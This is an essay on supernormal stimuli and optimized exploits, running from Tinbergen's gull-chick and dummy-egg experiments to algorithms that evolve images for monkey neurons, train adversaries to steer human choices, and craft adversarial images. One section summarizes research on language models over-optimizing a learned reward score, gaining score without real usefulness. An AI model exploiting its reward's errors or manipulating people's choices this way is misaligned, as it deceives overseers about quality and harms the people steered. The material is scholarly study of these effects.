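# Supernormal stimuli and engagement optimization as precedents for optimized ideas

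## What a supernormal stimulus is and what the comparison with ideas claims

A supernormal stimulus is an artificial or exaggerated object that draws a stronger response from an animal than the natural object the response evolved for. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen coined the term for the dummies that he and his students built. In one test, songbirds that lay small, pale blue eggs dappled with grey left them to sit on a bright blue plaster egg with black polka dots that was so big they kept sliding off. Writers have since used the concept to explain junk food, pornography and video games. A few have suggested that ideas can work the same way, so that a bad argument might draw a stronger response than a good one, roughly as the plaster egg did compared with the real eggs.

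A songbird can't look inside an egg, so it reacts to colour, markings and size, which in an ordinary nest go with a live egg of its own. These are cues, meaning features that a mind reacts to and that usually, but not always, go with the thing of value. Merit is what a good judge with enough time would value in the thing, such as nourishment in a food or truth and sound reasoning in an argument. Appeal is whatever pull a thing has beyond its merit. It isn't a fault in itself, since a well-told true story has plenty of it. The plaster egg has appeal but no merit. This makes it an exploit, which is an input that strongly triggers a cue but lacks the merit that the cue normally signals.

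Strong exploits seldom turn up by luck, so finding them usually takes a search, which here means any process that produces variants and keeps those that score best. Evolution is a search in this sense, and so are a designer revising a sketch, a company testing packages on its customers, and the training of a machine. The result depends on what the score measures. For example, a cook who keeps the recipes that people eat most eagerly, instead of those that nourish them best, will end up with food that people eat eagerly but that may not be nourishing.

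### How the idea travelled from eggs to systems of thought

Deirdre Barrett, an evolutionary psychologist at Harvard Medical School, applied Tinbergen's concept to human life at length in *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010). She argued that instincts for food, sex and territory evolved on the savannah and now misfire among manufactured goods. She pointed out that animals encounter supernormal stimuli mostly when experimenters build them, whereas people build their own. The Harvard Gazette's *Playing on our instincts* (2010) noted that a laboratory animal that escapes returns to natural stimuli, but people live among supernormal stimuli and have no such place to escape to.

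Most of Barrett's examples are objects and entertainments, but she also lists one kind of speech, "diatribes about menacing enemies", alongside sugary drinks, French fries and huge-eyed stuffed animals. Her book has a chapter on intellectual pursuits too, but it seems to make a different point. According to *Curb Your Darwinism*, Poe's critical review of the book, she holds that intense intellectual work feeds an innate desire for new and challenging problems. That would explain why people get hooked on puzzles, but not why they accept a false conclusion.

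Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and human reasoning, had set out the economics three years before in *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (2007). His main example was the candy bar, which holds more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything our ancestors ate, so a taste that once led people to healthy food now leads them to candy. He added that competing firms do the searching for such stimuli. A firm profits by tempting people slightly more than its closest rival does, even after the product has begun to harm the buyer. As an illustration, he supposed that a video game made 5% more addictive might take 50% of a rival's customers. He had no data for those figures, but the argument doesn't depend on them. Firms have no equally strong incentive to make food healthful, because buyers can't taste healthfulness. Hendlin (2018), in *I Am a Fake Loop*, later made a related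 charge against advertising, arguing that it excites instincts and then offers them goods that fail to satisfy.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen explicitly extended the comparison to ideas. In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), he argued that people use the feeling of clarity as a signal that they have thought enough, so a manipulator can exploit them by faking it. He compared the manipulator to an unhealthy restaurant, which can aim straight at deliciousness because it isn't trying to make its food healthy. Likewise, someone who doesn't care about accuracy can build what Nguyen calls an "extra-tasty system of thought".

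Poe objected that evolutionary psychologists often explain a trait they can observe by an ancestral environment they can't, and that such explanations remain hypotheses until somebody learns much more about that environment. This is a fair complaint against Barrett's book, but it does less harm to the comparison with ideas, which requires only that people respond to a cue today and that the cue can now vary independently of merit. An experimenter can check both without knowing where the response came from. The objection would weaken any claim that a given response is fixed and can't be unlearned, since habits and culture can also teach people to trust a cue, and presumably to stop trusting it.

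### The argument in steps

None of these writers sets the comparison out as a formal argument, but its parts are easy to assemble.

1. Minds judge things by cues, because they can rarely inspect merit directly.
2. Cues sometimes come apart from merit.
3. A search scored on people's responses will find places where they come apart.
4. People judge arguments by cues too.
5. So a search over arguments, scored on people's responses, will find exploits.

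The claim that minds judge by cues is the most secure. Nguyen defends it in an essay on what he calls hostile epistemology. He argues that people are limited and the world is far too big for any of them to understand, so they must take shortcuts and trust one another, and no amount of care would make them invulnerable. It follows almost immediately that cues sometimes don't match merit, because a cue that never failed would be as good as seeing merit directly, and nobody would need a shortcut.

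The claim about search is more open to dispute. The score doesn't distinguish a response earned by merit from one earned by appeal, so a search on responses has no built-in preference for either. Perhaps the easiest way to make a weak argument more convincing is to repair it, in which case the search would mostly produce better arguments. Nguyen's restaurant example suggests a reply. A writer who may say anything can use every argument open to an honest writer and many others, so the unconstrained writer's best argument must score at least as well as the honest writer's best. But whether the winning argument is dishonest depends on how strongly people respond to merit, which has to be measured.

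Arguments differ from objects such as food because a rebuttal can change how a person responds to them. A reader can put an argument down, look up a fact, ask a friend who disagrees, and come back a week later in a different mood. Barrett makes the more general point that humans are the only animal able to notice that they are sitting on a plaster egg and climb off. People therefore have ways to recover that a songbird lacks, but they still rely on cues, because the friend judges by cues too, and so does the reader when deciding which friend to ask.

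### A weak conclusion and a strong one

"Search will find exploits" has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, ideas optimized against people's responses convince people more than their merit warrants, so a sensible audience should discount them somewhat. On the strong reading, some ideas would be nearly irresistible whatever their merit, and a sufficiently powerful search would find them.

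Even a lopsided preference for one thing over another is far from an inability to refuse it. The bird on the plaster egg makes the strong reading easy to picture, so the example needs some care. Yudkowsky's essay opens with at least three people who died after playing online games for days without rest, which is about as close to irresistible as a product gets. He says such deaths were still the exception as of 2007, but warns that competition between manufacturers could make the problem a lot worse. A stimulus can overwhelm a few people while affecting the rest only a little, and an average across everyone would hide the difference.

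### A small model of merit and appeal

Some arithmetic helps to separate the two readings. Give every idea a merit M and an appeal A, both measured from the average idea, and let its score with an audience be their sum, S = M + A. Suppose for now that merit and appeal are independent and that each follows a bell curve. Somebody tests many ideas and keeps the top scorer. For an idea with score s, the expected merit is

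E[M | S = s] = s · var(M) / (var(M) + var(A))

where var is the variance, the square of the spread (the standard deviation). In words, merit and appeal share the score in proportion to their variances.

If both spreads are 1, the scores have a spread of √2, about 1.41. The best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 spreads above the middle, so the winning idea scores about 4.58, and half of that, 2.29, is merit. Selecting directly on merit would give a merit of 3.24. Testing on an audience therefore yields less merit than that, but still more than picking an idea at random, which gives 0 on average.

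If the standard deviation of appeal is instead three times that of merit (variances of 9 and 1), the best of 1,000 ideas scores about 10.2, and only a tenth of that, about 1.0, is merit. The audience likes this winner more than twice as much as the earlier one, but it has less than half the merit. Searching a million ideas instead of 1,000 raises the winner's merit only to about 1.5, while its appeal rises from 9.2 to 13.8.

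These numbers illustrate the weak conclusion. Surplus appeal shows up whenever appeal varies at all, even without a manipulator or ill will. They also count against the strong conclusion, because merit keeps rising as the search grows. Two changes to the assumptions can alter that result.

One is to let merit and appeal trade off, since accurate claims often need dull qualifications. If the correlation between merit and appeal is −0.5 and appeal is still three times as variable, the idea selected from 1,000 is about 0.6 *below* average in merit, and searching through more ideas lowers its merit further. With bell curves, this reversal happens whenever the correlation is below −(spread of merit / spread of appeal), which is −1/3 here. It can't happen if the two spreads are equal.

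The other change is to give appeal a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under the bell curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied the same sum for language models trained on a learned score of what people want. In their version, merit is the true usefulness of an output and appeal is the error in the score. They proved that if the two are independent, and the error's tail is heavy enough compared with that of usefulness, the expected usefulness of outputs scoring above a threshold falls back to the average for all outputs as the threshold rises. If the error instead has a sufficiently light tail, like the bell curve's, and usefulness has no upper bound, expected usefulness grows without limit.

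This happens because, with a heavy tail, an enormous score is much more likely to come from one extreme value of appeal than from good merit and good appeal together. An idea with that much appeal scores high whatever its merit. Suppose that merit has a spread of 1, that appeal is never below 1, and that the chance of appeal exceeding some number *a* is 1/*a*². Ideas that score above 3 then have an average merit of about 0.85. Above 10 the average is about 0.2, and above 100 it is about 0.02. A little search therefore raises average merit, but a lot of search undoes the gain. The theorem concerns thresholds, but it also applies to keeping the best of many ideas, because the winner is always a draw from the ideas that beat the runner-up, and the runner-up's score rises as the number of ideas grows.

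Whether real appeal has such a tail is still an open question after the paper's evidence. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from open reward models, the programs that assign the learned score, and found them mostly consistent with light tails. But a program's ratings of text are rather different from an argument's appeal to a human reader. They also warn that error and usefulness don't seem to be independent in practice, and they give an example of how much this can matter. In the example, the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of usefulness, but it varies only among middling outputs. The highest scores then all go to middling outputs, so heavy selection again yields only average usefulness. The equivalent for ideas would be a world in which only mediocre claims can be embellished.

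Even the heavy-tailed case supports only half of the strong conclusion. In the model, the winning ideas have no more merit than average, but their high scores don't mean that nobody can refuse them. If the score is the share of listeners who come to agree, it can't exceed 100%, so it can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense, though it could still behave as if it did over the range that matters.

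### Four questions for every case

Foods, games, headlines and chatbots differ so much that comparing them requires a common set of questions: what the cue stands for, who or what does the searching, how large the measured gain in response is, and what limits that gain.

For the candy bar, three of the answers are fairly easy. Sweetness, salt and fat stand for nourishment, and competing manufacturers do the searching. Yudkowsky thought willpower was a weak limit, since resisting takes effort and people evolved to resist milder temptations. Nguyen is more hopeful, because many people have already learned to distrust food that is a little too delicious, and he thinks they could learn to distrust ideas that are too appealing. The size of the gain is harder to establish. Neither of them measures how much more strongly people respond to the engineered thing than to the ordinary one, and without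 that number a case can't show whether surplus appeal is a nuisance or something much worse.

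## Gull chicks, giant eggs and why exaggeration works

Gull chicks respond more strongly to some exaggerated features, and the increase is easy to measure. A newly hatched herring gull pecks at its parent's bill, which is yellow with a red spot near the tip, and the parent responds by bringing up half-digested food. The bill is therefore a vital cue for the chick, which relies on its parents for every meal. A biologist can hold up a painted model in place of the parent, count the pecks in a set time, and change one feature of the model at a time.

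### The red rod

Tinbergen and his colleague A. C. Perdeck published the best-known experiments of this kind in 1950. They showed newly hatched gull chicks a series of model heads, including flat cardboard ones, and counted the pecks at each. Changing the shape of the head or removing it made no difference, but the bill did matter. An unnaturally long, thin bill drew more pecks than a normal one. The strongest stimulus was a thin red rod with three white bands near its pointed tip, which drew more pecks than even a realistic three-dimensional head.

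Tinbergen and Perdeck didn't test this difference statistically. The best numbers come from Ross-Smith's 2009 Cardiff doctoral thesis, *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, which studied a close relative of the herring gull on Flat Holm, an island in the Bristol Channel. The chicks in her main rod experiments hatched in an incubator and had never seen a parent. She showed them each model for 30 seconds. Three experiments included both the rod and a plain card head, along with other models that varied between experiments.

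| Other models in the experiment | Chicks | Pecks at the card head | Pecks at the rod | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A head seen from below | 31 | 17.1 | 21.7 | 27% |
| Heads with one feature of the rod | 22 | 10.4 | 20.9 | 101% |
| Heads with three features of the rod | 22 | 20.1 | 22.0 | 9% |

The last of these gains was too small to be statistically significant. The rod scored about the same every time, so nearly all of the variation comes from responses to the ordinary head. Ross-Smith suggests that a run of highly attractive models raised the chicks' general level of pecking. Day-old chicks may also have a maximum pecking rate, which they reach with the rod but usually not with the head. Either way, the strength of the supernormal stimulus relative to the ordinary one varies even for one species and one rod. The largest gain here was a doubling, which is far from making the rod irresistible.

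A stimulus can look much more powerful when it is offered beside a rival than when it is shown alone. Ross-Smith offered ten chicks two red strips of card at once, one plain and one with three white stripes. When the stripes were 3 mm wide, the striped strip got 16.3 pecks on average and the plain one 1.4, a ratio of nearly 12 to 1. When she showed models one at a time, the rod got 22.0 pecks and a head with all its features except the stripes got 14.1, a ratio of only about 1.6 to 1. The models weren't identical in the two tests, so the comparison is rough, but it fits what Yudkowsky supposed about video games, that one with a slightly stronger pull than its rivals could win a large share of the customers.

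### Correcting the record on the red spot

Another equally famous result from the same research is Tinbergen's supposed finding that chicks peck at a red spot more than at a black one or one of any other colour. Acronym Required (2009) remarks that most college biology textbooks feature this study. But in Tinbergen's first data, from 1947, the chicks pecked more at a model with a black spot.

In a 1949 paper, Tinbergen blamed his method. He had tested red, black, blue, white and yellow spots, but had shown the natural red one much more often than the rest, and he thought the chicks had got used to it and stopped responding. He never reran the full experiment. He compared only red and black, showing them equally often, and found that the chicks preferred red. He used this result to calculate a correction factor, which he applied to the old data. According to a Nature news story reposted on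 *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, he was open about the correction at first but had stopped mentioning it by the time of his 1951 and 1953 books.

Tinbergen left some of his field notes behind when he moved from Leiden, according to Machteld (2013), whose doctoral supervisor was Carel ten Cate. About sixty years after the original work, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues repeated the experiment with replicas of the original models in *Tinbergen revisited* (2009). When they showed red more often than the other colours, as Tinbergen had done, it wasn't the favourite. When they showed all the models equally often, as he later claimed to have done, red came first and the ranking of the others stayed the same. Tinbergen was therefore right about the chicks, although he described an experiment he hadn't carried out. The Nature reporter quoted in *Taking science on faith* (2009) compared his account to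 "an anecdote that became slightly more legendary each time its author retold the story".

The correction doesn't affect the rod result, which came from separate experiments and appeared again in Ross-Smith's chicks. It also shows that chicks lost interest disproportionately in the red spot when they saw it too often, so even an inborn response to a favourite cue can wear off within one series of tests.

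### What makes the rod work

The rod differs from a gull's bill in its length, thinness, overall redness and white stripes. Ross-Smith added each of these features separately to the card head, which on its own drew 10.4 pecks. Extra length added 0.6 pecks, thinness 0.1, redness 3.5 and stripes 6.7, for a total of about 11, close to the 10.5 added by the complete rod. The chicks behaved roughly as if they were adding up points for separate features without checking whether the whole thing looked like a parent, which would explain how an object so unlike a gull can draw more pecks.

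When Ross-Smith started from all four features and removed one, the effects no longer added up. Most of the models still scored nearly as well as the rod, and only removing the stripes or the red colour made a significant difference. Once a model has enough of the right features, adding another seems to raise its score very little.

Exaggerating a feature doesn't always strengthen the response. In 1959, Hailman showed cardboard heads to wild laughing gull chicks in North Carolina (*Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head*). The normal bill drew 26.8 pecks a minute and a very long, thin one drew 20.7, while short and rounded bills drew about 10. He tested only nine chicks on these models, and the difference between the normal and long bills wasn't significant, but there is no sign of the advantage that a long, thin bill has with herring gull chicks. Quine and Cullen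 (1964) found that Arctic tern chicks pecked less at a plain red beak, like their parents' in the breeding season, than at a red beak tipped with black (*The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura*).

Tinbergen and Perdeck explained the rod's effect by how a chick sees its parent's bill. Crouching underneath, the chick would see a narrow bill with a stretched red spot, so a preference for long, thin, red things would help it at its first meal. Hailman found the idea plausible. Ross-Smith tested it by painting a model of the head as seen from underneath, which drew 16.2 pecks, slightly fewer than the ordinary profile. The explanation also doesn't account for the effect of white stripes, which no large white-headed gull has on its bill, or for why the chicks responded more strongly to the rod as they got older.

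She prefers the explanation that the rod looks like food. Parents feed young chicks many worms and small fish, which are often thin, reddish and segmented, and she watched chicks on Flat Holm receive reddish ragworms. She also cites other researchers' earlier observation that chicks peep at model heads but stay nearly silent while pecking at rods, as if they took the rod for a meal. This evidence is suggestive at best, and she accepts that the response could instead be an accident of how the chick's nervous system is built.

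### Giant eggs and beer bottles

Adult birds make comparable mistakes about eggs. Ross-Smith's review lists unusually strong responses to particular egg sizes and colours in herring gulls, oystercatchers, greylag geese and pied flycatchers. To study these responses, Gerard Baerends, a student of Tinbergen's, swapped dummy eggs for real ones in a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, he painted about two hundred dummies with different patterns and made others that were glass, square or giant. Across such studies, birds have tended to favour eggs that are larger, more strongly coloured and more boldly marked than their own.

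Experimenters made all of these dummies to elicit a response, but a supernormal stimulus can also arise by accident. *Beetles on the Bottle* (1983), by the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz, reported that male *Julodimorpha bakewelli*, a large Australian beetle, were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were short, brown and studded with small glass beads, which presumably gave them the colour and glitter of a female's wing cases on a much larger scale.

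The bottle is a pure exploit, since it offers a beetle nothing, yet nobody searched over beetles' responses to find it. Strong exploits can therefore arise by luck, helped by the enormous variety of objects people have thrown away and the great many that insects have come across. The brewer had no reason to make later bottles even more attractive to beetles. A search would have done so, and a computer could try far more variants than Baerends could paint.

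### Peak shift

Some preferences for exaggeration are learned. In 1959, H. M. Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a key lit with yellowish-green light of 550 nanometres, but not when the light had a slightly longer wavelength. In later tests, the birds pecked most at around 540 nanometres, a colour that had never earned them food but was further from the unrewarded one. Psychologists call this peak shift.

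The usual explanation takes only a few steps. Reward builds up a tendency to respond that is strongest at the rewarded colour and spreads to similar ones. Missing out on a reward builds up a weaker tendency to hold back, centred on the unrewarded colour. The bird's behaviour reflects the difference between the two. If both tendencies follow bell-shaped curves of the same width, and the tendency to hold back is half as strong, then

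net response = exp(−x²/2) − ½ · exp(−(x − 1)²/2)

where x is the distance from the rewarded colour, measured in widths of the curve, and the unrewarded colour is at x = 1. Holding back lowers the response everywhere, but most of all on the side of the unrewarded colour, so the highest point moves to the other side, to x = −0.29. The response there is 0.74, compared with 0.70 at the rewarded colour itself.

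In this example the exaggerated stimulus produces a response only 6% stronger than the real one does, and further exaggeration removes the advantage. By x = −3 the response has almost vanished, because a colour that different no longer reminds the bird of the one that brought food. Peak shift therefore predicts a preference for moderate exaggeration. It also can't fully explain the behaviour of Ross-Smith's incubator chicks, since nobody had trained them to tell a parent from anything else.

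### One-sided selection

The psychologist J. E. R. Staddon argued in 1975 that natural selection can produce a similar bias without any training when only errors in one direction reduce an animal's fitness. Suppose a bird's real eggs are always between 60 and 70 mm long, and the longer ones are more likely to hatch. One bird prefers the egg closest to 70 mm, and another prefers the biggest. They make the same choices among real eggs and raise the same number of young, so selection can't favour the more accurate preference. If an experimenter adds a 140 mm dummy, only the second bird will choose it over a real egg.

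If this is right, a preference should stay sharp on the side where mistakes were common and run on without limit on the other. The songbird that keeps sliding off its plaster egg fits well. The gull chicks fit only partly. Ross-Smith tried rods of seven thicknesses on 54 chicks. Pecks rose by 40% as the rod went from 1 mm to 3 mm, levelled off, and then fell by 16% between 4.5 mm and 12 mm. The curve is lopsided, as Staddon's argument would lead one to expect, but it does turn down on the far side. (The steep side has a duller explanation as well, since a chick may simply have trouble seeing or hitting a 1 mm rod.)

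The same argument applies to cues in general. A cue that reliably indicates merit within the range where it has been tested may not do so outside that range, and a search scored on responses is likely to go outside it.

### Hidden preferences

Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak gave the most general explanation in 1993, using computer simulations. They let small neural networks, simple programs loosely modelled on nerve cells, evolve to recognise one kind of simplified image and ignore others. The networks succeeded, but they also responded more strongly to some images that had never appeared during their evolution than to the kind they had evolved to recognise. Enquist and Arak called these responses hidden preferences because they don't affect behaviour until a stimulus triggers them. If the images, which act as signals, can evolve too, they evolve towards whatever the networks respond to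 most strongly, even when it is of no use to the networks.

This is less surprising given the number of possible images. Even a grid of six by six cells, each black or white, can show 2³⁶ different images, or about 69 billion. Selection acts on the recogniser's responses to only a tiny number of them. Responses to the rest are by-products, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if none of those images drew a stronger response than the real thing.

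Marian Stamp Dawkins and Tim Guilford, among others, objected that networks this simple are a poor substitute for a real nervous system. The objection has some merit, because a real bird has to recognise its mate from many angles and in changing light, and this extra practice may remove some of the odd preferences that a small network would keep. But a real bird's eye can register vastly more images than a toy grid, so there are many more images for which a hidden preference could survive.

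Evidence from animals is a better guide than either argument. Ross-Smith's review describes female least auklets that favour males with crests, although males of their species have none, and females of a frog species that prefer calls ending in a suffix their own males never produce. Gull chicks may offer another case. In *Brightness Dependence of Colour Preferences in Herring Gull Chicks*, Delius and Thompson let chicks walk towards one of two lit panels. The chicks chose red over green in 69% to 81% of trials, even as the red light varied tenfold in brightness. Earlier tests had shown that they also like blue. Delius and Thompson call this mysterious, and it could even be dangerous for chicks on a cliff above the sea. This evidence shows that hidden preferences aren't just a product of toy networks, but not that they are as common as the simulations imply.

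### How far a parasite can exaggerate

Ross-Smith suggests that gulls haven't evolved white stripes, even though the stripes excite chicks so much, because they would do more harm than good. A chick that pecked at full speed would burn energy, and it might not turn from the bill to the food in time. The parents would be exploiting their own offspring, so any harm to the chick would be a loss to them too. A prospective mate could probably also learn little from stripes, whereas the red pigment comes from the diet and shows how healthy a bird is.

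A cuckoo has no such stake in its hosts. Its chick has a huge, colourful gape and, in a reed warbler's nest, a begging call that sounds like a whole brood. In *Parasites and Supernormal Manipulation* (2001), Øistein Holen and colleagues modelled how much such a parasite can exaggerate when hosts can either accept every chick or reject those that signal too strongly. In the model, exaggeration works only if the parasite's signal stays below a threshold, which depends on how common parasites are. If the best signal for the parasite lies above that threshold, hosts that reject strongly begging chicks leave more offspring than hosts that accept every chick, and the deception breaks down.

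A simplified version of the reasoning shows why a rarer parasite can exaggerate more. A host that refuses the strongest beggars avoids raising cuckoos, but also loses any of its own chicks that beg that hard. Suppose that raising a cuckoo harms the host as much as raising a genuine chick benefits it, and that the begging of genuine chicks follows a bell curve. If 2% of the chicks that hosts meet are cuckoos, refusal helps the host only when fewer than about 2% of genuine chicks beg as strongly as the cuckoo does. The cuckoo can therefore safely beg at up to about 2.0 standard deviations above the average for genuine chicks. This limit drops to about 0.7 if 20% are cuckoos and rises to about 3.1 if only one in a thousand is.

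This limit takes generations to form, because suspicious hosts have to outbreed trusting ones. It therefore gives no protection against something as new as a beer bottle. People can learn to be suspicious much faster, but they face the same trade-off, since anyone who rejects every unusually convincing argument will also reject some good ones. An audience that rarely encounters manipulation has good reason to accept a very convincing argument, which leaves it vulnerable if manipulation suddenly becomes common.

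## Images and games designed by algorithms to mislead brains

Tinbergen, Baerends and Ross-Smith had to guess which features might matter to a bird and then build the models by hand. An algorithm can test thousands of stimuli in an afternoon without a theory of why any of them works.

### Pictures evolved for a single neuron

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, ran a search of this kind on neurons in macaque monkeys. They used an image generator, a neural network that had learned from more than a million photographs to turn a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. The search repeated a simple loop:

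1. The generator produces 40 pictures, which at first are random grey textures.
2. A monkey keeps its eyes on a fixed point while each picture appears for a tenth of a second, and an electrode counts how often the neuron fires.
3. The algorithm keeps the ten best pictures and breeds 30 new ones, by mixing and randomly altering the number lists behind pictures that scored well.
4. The new set of 40 goes back to the monkey.

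The loop ran for up to 250 rounds over one to three hours, depending on how long the monkey was willing to keep looking. A full run tested about 7,500 pictures. The search can succeed after testing such a tiny fraction of the possibilities because each round starts from the best pictures of the last, so small improvements add up.

Ponce and colleagues ran 46 of these experiments on six monkeys, all in the inferior temporal cortex, where many neurons respond to complex things such as faces. In 45 of the experiments, the neurons' response to the evolving pictures rose significantly. The average rise was between 25 and 84 spikes (nerve impulses) per second, depending on the monkey. Responses to ordinary reference pictures, which the monkeys saw throughout, mostly stayed level or fell slightly, so the neurons weren't just becoming more excitable.

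The comparison with natural images is less one-sided. The strongest responses to evolved and natural pictures differed significantly in 25 of the 46 experiments, and the evolved picture produced the stronger response in 24 of those. In the other 21, the difference was not significant. The researchers compared the evolved pictures with at most a few thousand natural ones, so a better natural picture may well exist for some of these neurons.

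They also ran the same search on an artificial neural network as a check, which allowed a much larger comparison. In their example, a unit that detects honeycombs responded about 40% more strongly to an evolved picture than to the best of more than 1.4 million photographs. That gain is within the range Ross-Smith measured for the red rod.

Many of the winning pictures don't look like anything recognizable. Among 2,550 natural images, one neuron responded best to the faces and torsos of monkeys. Three searches guided by its responses each produced a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown patch with dark spots, which looks only a bit like a monkey. Ponce and colleagues suggest that such pictures may extend the features a neuron responds to beyond anything the animal would normally see. We would expect this from Staddon's argument about one-sided selection, although experience also shapes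 these responses. Natural images did better at a few sites. At one of them, where the difference was only about 4% of the site's maximum rate, the best images were photographs of a member of the animal-care staff in a mask and gown, whom the monkeys saw every day.

The search also worked when its score was the average response of an array of up to 32 recording sites, rather than the response of a single neuron. This matters because perception depends on a great many neurons. In the three monkeys tested this way, 61%, 93% and 99.5% of the sites increased their firing. But the monkeys only had to hold their gaze, so the experiment doesn't show whether they found the pictures attractive or would have acted to see them again.

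### Searching against a model instead of a brain

Ponce's loop needs a live neuron at every step. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, avoided this by using an artificial neural network as a stand-in for the monkey's visual system. They used the network to design images that would produce a chosen pattern of activity in V4, an earlier visual area, and then showed the images to monkeys. The images predictably pushed the targeted sites beyond their natural levels of activity. The images could also control the pattern of activity across a whole population of neurons, though not perfectly.

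Searching with a model is a big practical advance because a computer can try far more images than researchers can show a monkey. But the search scores images on the model's response, so it will exploit the model's mistakes as readily as the brain's. Researchers therefore need to test every such result on the real subject.

More recent work has used similar methods to map what neurons respond to:

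- *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2025) describes images built to produce the weakest response from monkey neurons as well as the strongest. A search can evidently be aimed in either direction.
- *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) reports that a mouse neuron has a whole family of different images that excite it strongly. Randomly altered versions of its best image were closer to that image than any member of the family, yet got only about 55% of the family's response. Strong inputs are therefore plentiful but hard to hit by chance.
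- *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) extends the search to a model of the human amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion. The score there was the model's predicted activity, which is some way from a feeling in a person.

### A program trained to steer choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, applied the same strategy to human behaviour. They first recorded people playing a simple game under ordinary conditions and trained a small neural network on the records to predict each player's next move from the moves and rewards so far. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer this model player towards a chosen behaviour. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries outputs and is adjusted towards those that earn a higher score. Finally, they tested the adversary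 on new human players.

In the first game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and saw either a happy face, which earned them one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay. Its aim was to make players prefer one square, the target. It couldn't do this by putting more rewards on the target, because it had to assign exactly 25 to each square. A player who always chose the same square would therefore have collected 25 rewards, whichever square it was.

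The 157 human players chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one would naively expect from equal rewards. The adversary achieved this mostly through timing, rewarding the target when a player was likely to choose it and the other square when the player was unlikely to choose it. For example, when players tended to return to the target after one unrewarded try elsewhere, the adversary would put a reward on the other square just after they left it.

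The second game tested self-control. In each of 350 trials, players saw one of two shapes. They had to press the space bar for the common shape, which appeared in 90% of trials, and hold back for the rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it received no information about how a given player was doing. Players made 11.7 errors on average, 23% more than the 9.5 made when the order was random, but the error rate rose only from about 2.7% to 3.3% of trials. The adversary put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people make more errors, but kept them spread out because a cluster would have made players more careful.

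The third game was about trust. In each of ten rounds, a player received 20 units and could invest some of them with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary chose what share to return. One version of the adversary, trained to earn as much as possible, repaid generously at first, cut repayments sharply once players were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. Another version, trained to make the two sides' earnings equal, left a significantly smaller gap between them than either the first version or the random partner. The same method can therefore encourage fair dealing or exploit people, depending on the score it is trained to optimize.

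The success of these exploits depended heavily on what the adversary had been trained against. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard computer procedure for learning from rewards. It drew Q-learning to the target 73% of the time, but the model of human players only 58% of the time. The adversary trained on the human model drew that model to the target 76% of the time, real people 70%, and Q-learning only 55%. Someone who wants to exploit a particular audience therefore needs good data on how that audience behaves.

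In a 2026 follow-up, *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues tried to locate the weakness in the players by fitting much smaller networks that are easier to interpret. They found that in the two-square game the adversary changed how the model player responded to going unrewarded, but not how it responded to rewards. This is consistent with the tactic of hiding the other square's payoffs. They also report that a person's ordinary pattern of choices predicts how susceptible that person is, with a correlation of −0.60. The work looks preliminary, since another abstract with the same title describes a change to the whole pattern of responses instead of a part of it. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) uses the two-square and trust games to look for similar weaknesses in language models.

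### Pictures that fool machines and slightly sway people

A program can search for a faint pattern that, when added to a photograph of an elephant, makes an image classifier confidently label it a clock. To most people the photograph still looks like an elephant with a little noise. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested whether such patterns also affect people in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*.

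In their most telling experiment, participants could look at two altered copies of the same photograph for as long as they liked. One copy had a pattern that pushed machines towards "cat", for example, and the other had a pattern that pushed them towards "truck". Some participants had to decide which of two copies of an omelette photograph looked more like a cat. This question was useful because the omelette itself gave no reason to pick either copy. In some blocks of trials, the researchers instead asked which copy looked more like a truck. Participants' answers about the same pair changed accordingly, so they weren't just choosing the cleaner picture.

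With the faintest patterns, which changed each pixel by no more than 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, 52% of people's choices matched the copy that the machines would have chosen, compared with 50% by chance. A neural network that had played no part in designing the patterns chose that copy 85.3% of the time. The small effect on people appeared only when they had almost nothing else to base their choice on. Stronger patterns had a larger effect, and averaged over changes of 2 to 16 steps, people's choices shifted by between 5 and 7 percentage points. Even at 16 steps, people made relatively few mistakes when asked to name a single altered picture.

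Dujmović and colleagues questioned earlier claims of this kind in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), arguing that the agreement between people and machines was weak and depended on the choice of images and answers. For example, one machine labelled a fluorescent orange curve a volcano. People might well choose the same label if no other option resembled the curve, so Dujmović's team offered alternatives such as a lighter and a table lamp. Veerabadran's design largely avoids this problem because both copies use the same photograph and answer options, and only the added pattern differs.

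The effect is real but tiny. It isn't an upper limit, because the search selected changes for their effect on machines, not on people. The kind of network also mattered. When participants compared patterns made with two kinds, they favoured the kind whose patterns followed the edges in the photograph more closely. Veerabadran and colleagues worry that someone might use similar changes to make a politician's face look more trustworthy, but they tested only visible categories such as cats and bottles.

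### What time to think could change

A search can evidently find exploits in single neurons and in simple repeated choices. The implications for arguments are less clear, because none of these experiments gave people much to reason about. The omelette question has no right answer, so unlimited viewing time couldn't help anyone find one. In the game with the happy and sad faces, careful thought wouldn't have revealed the rewards on the square a player hadn't chosen.

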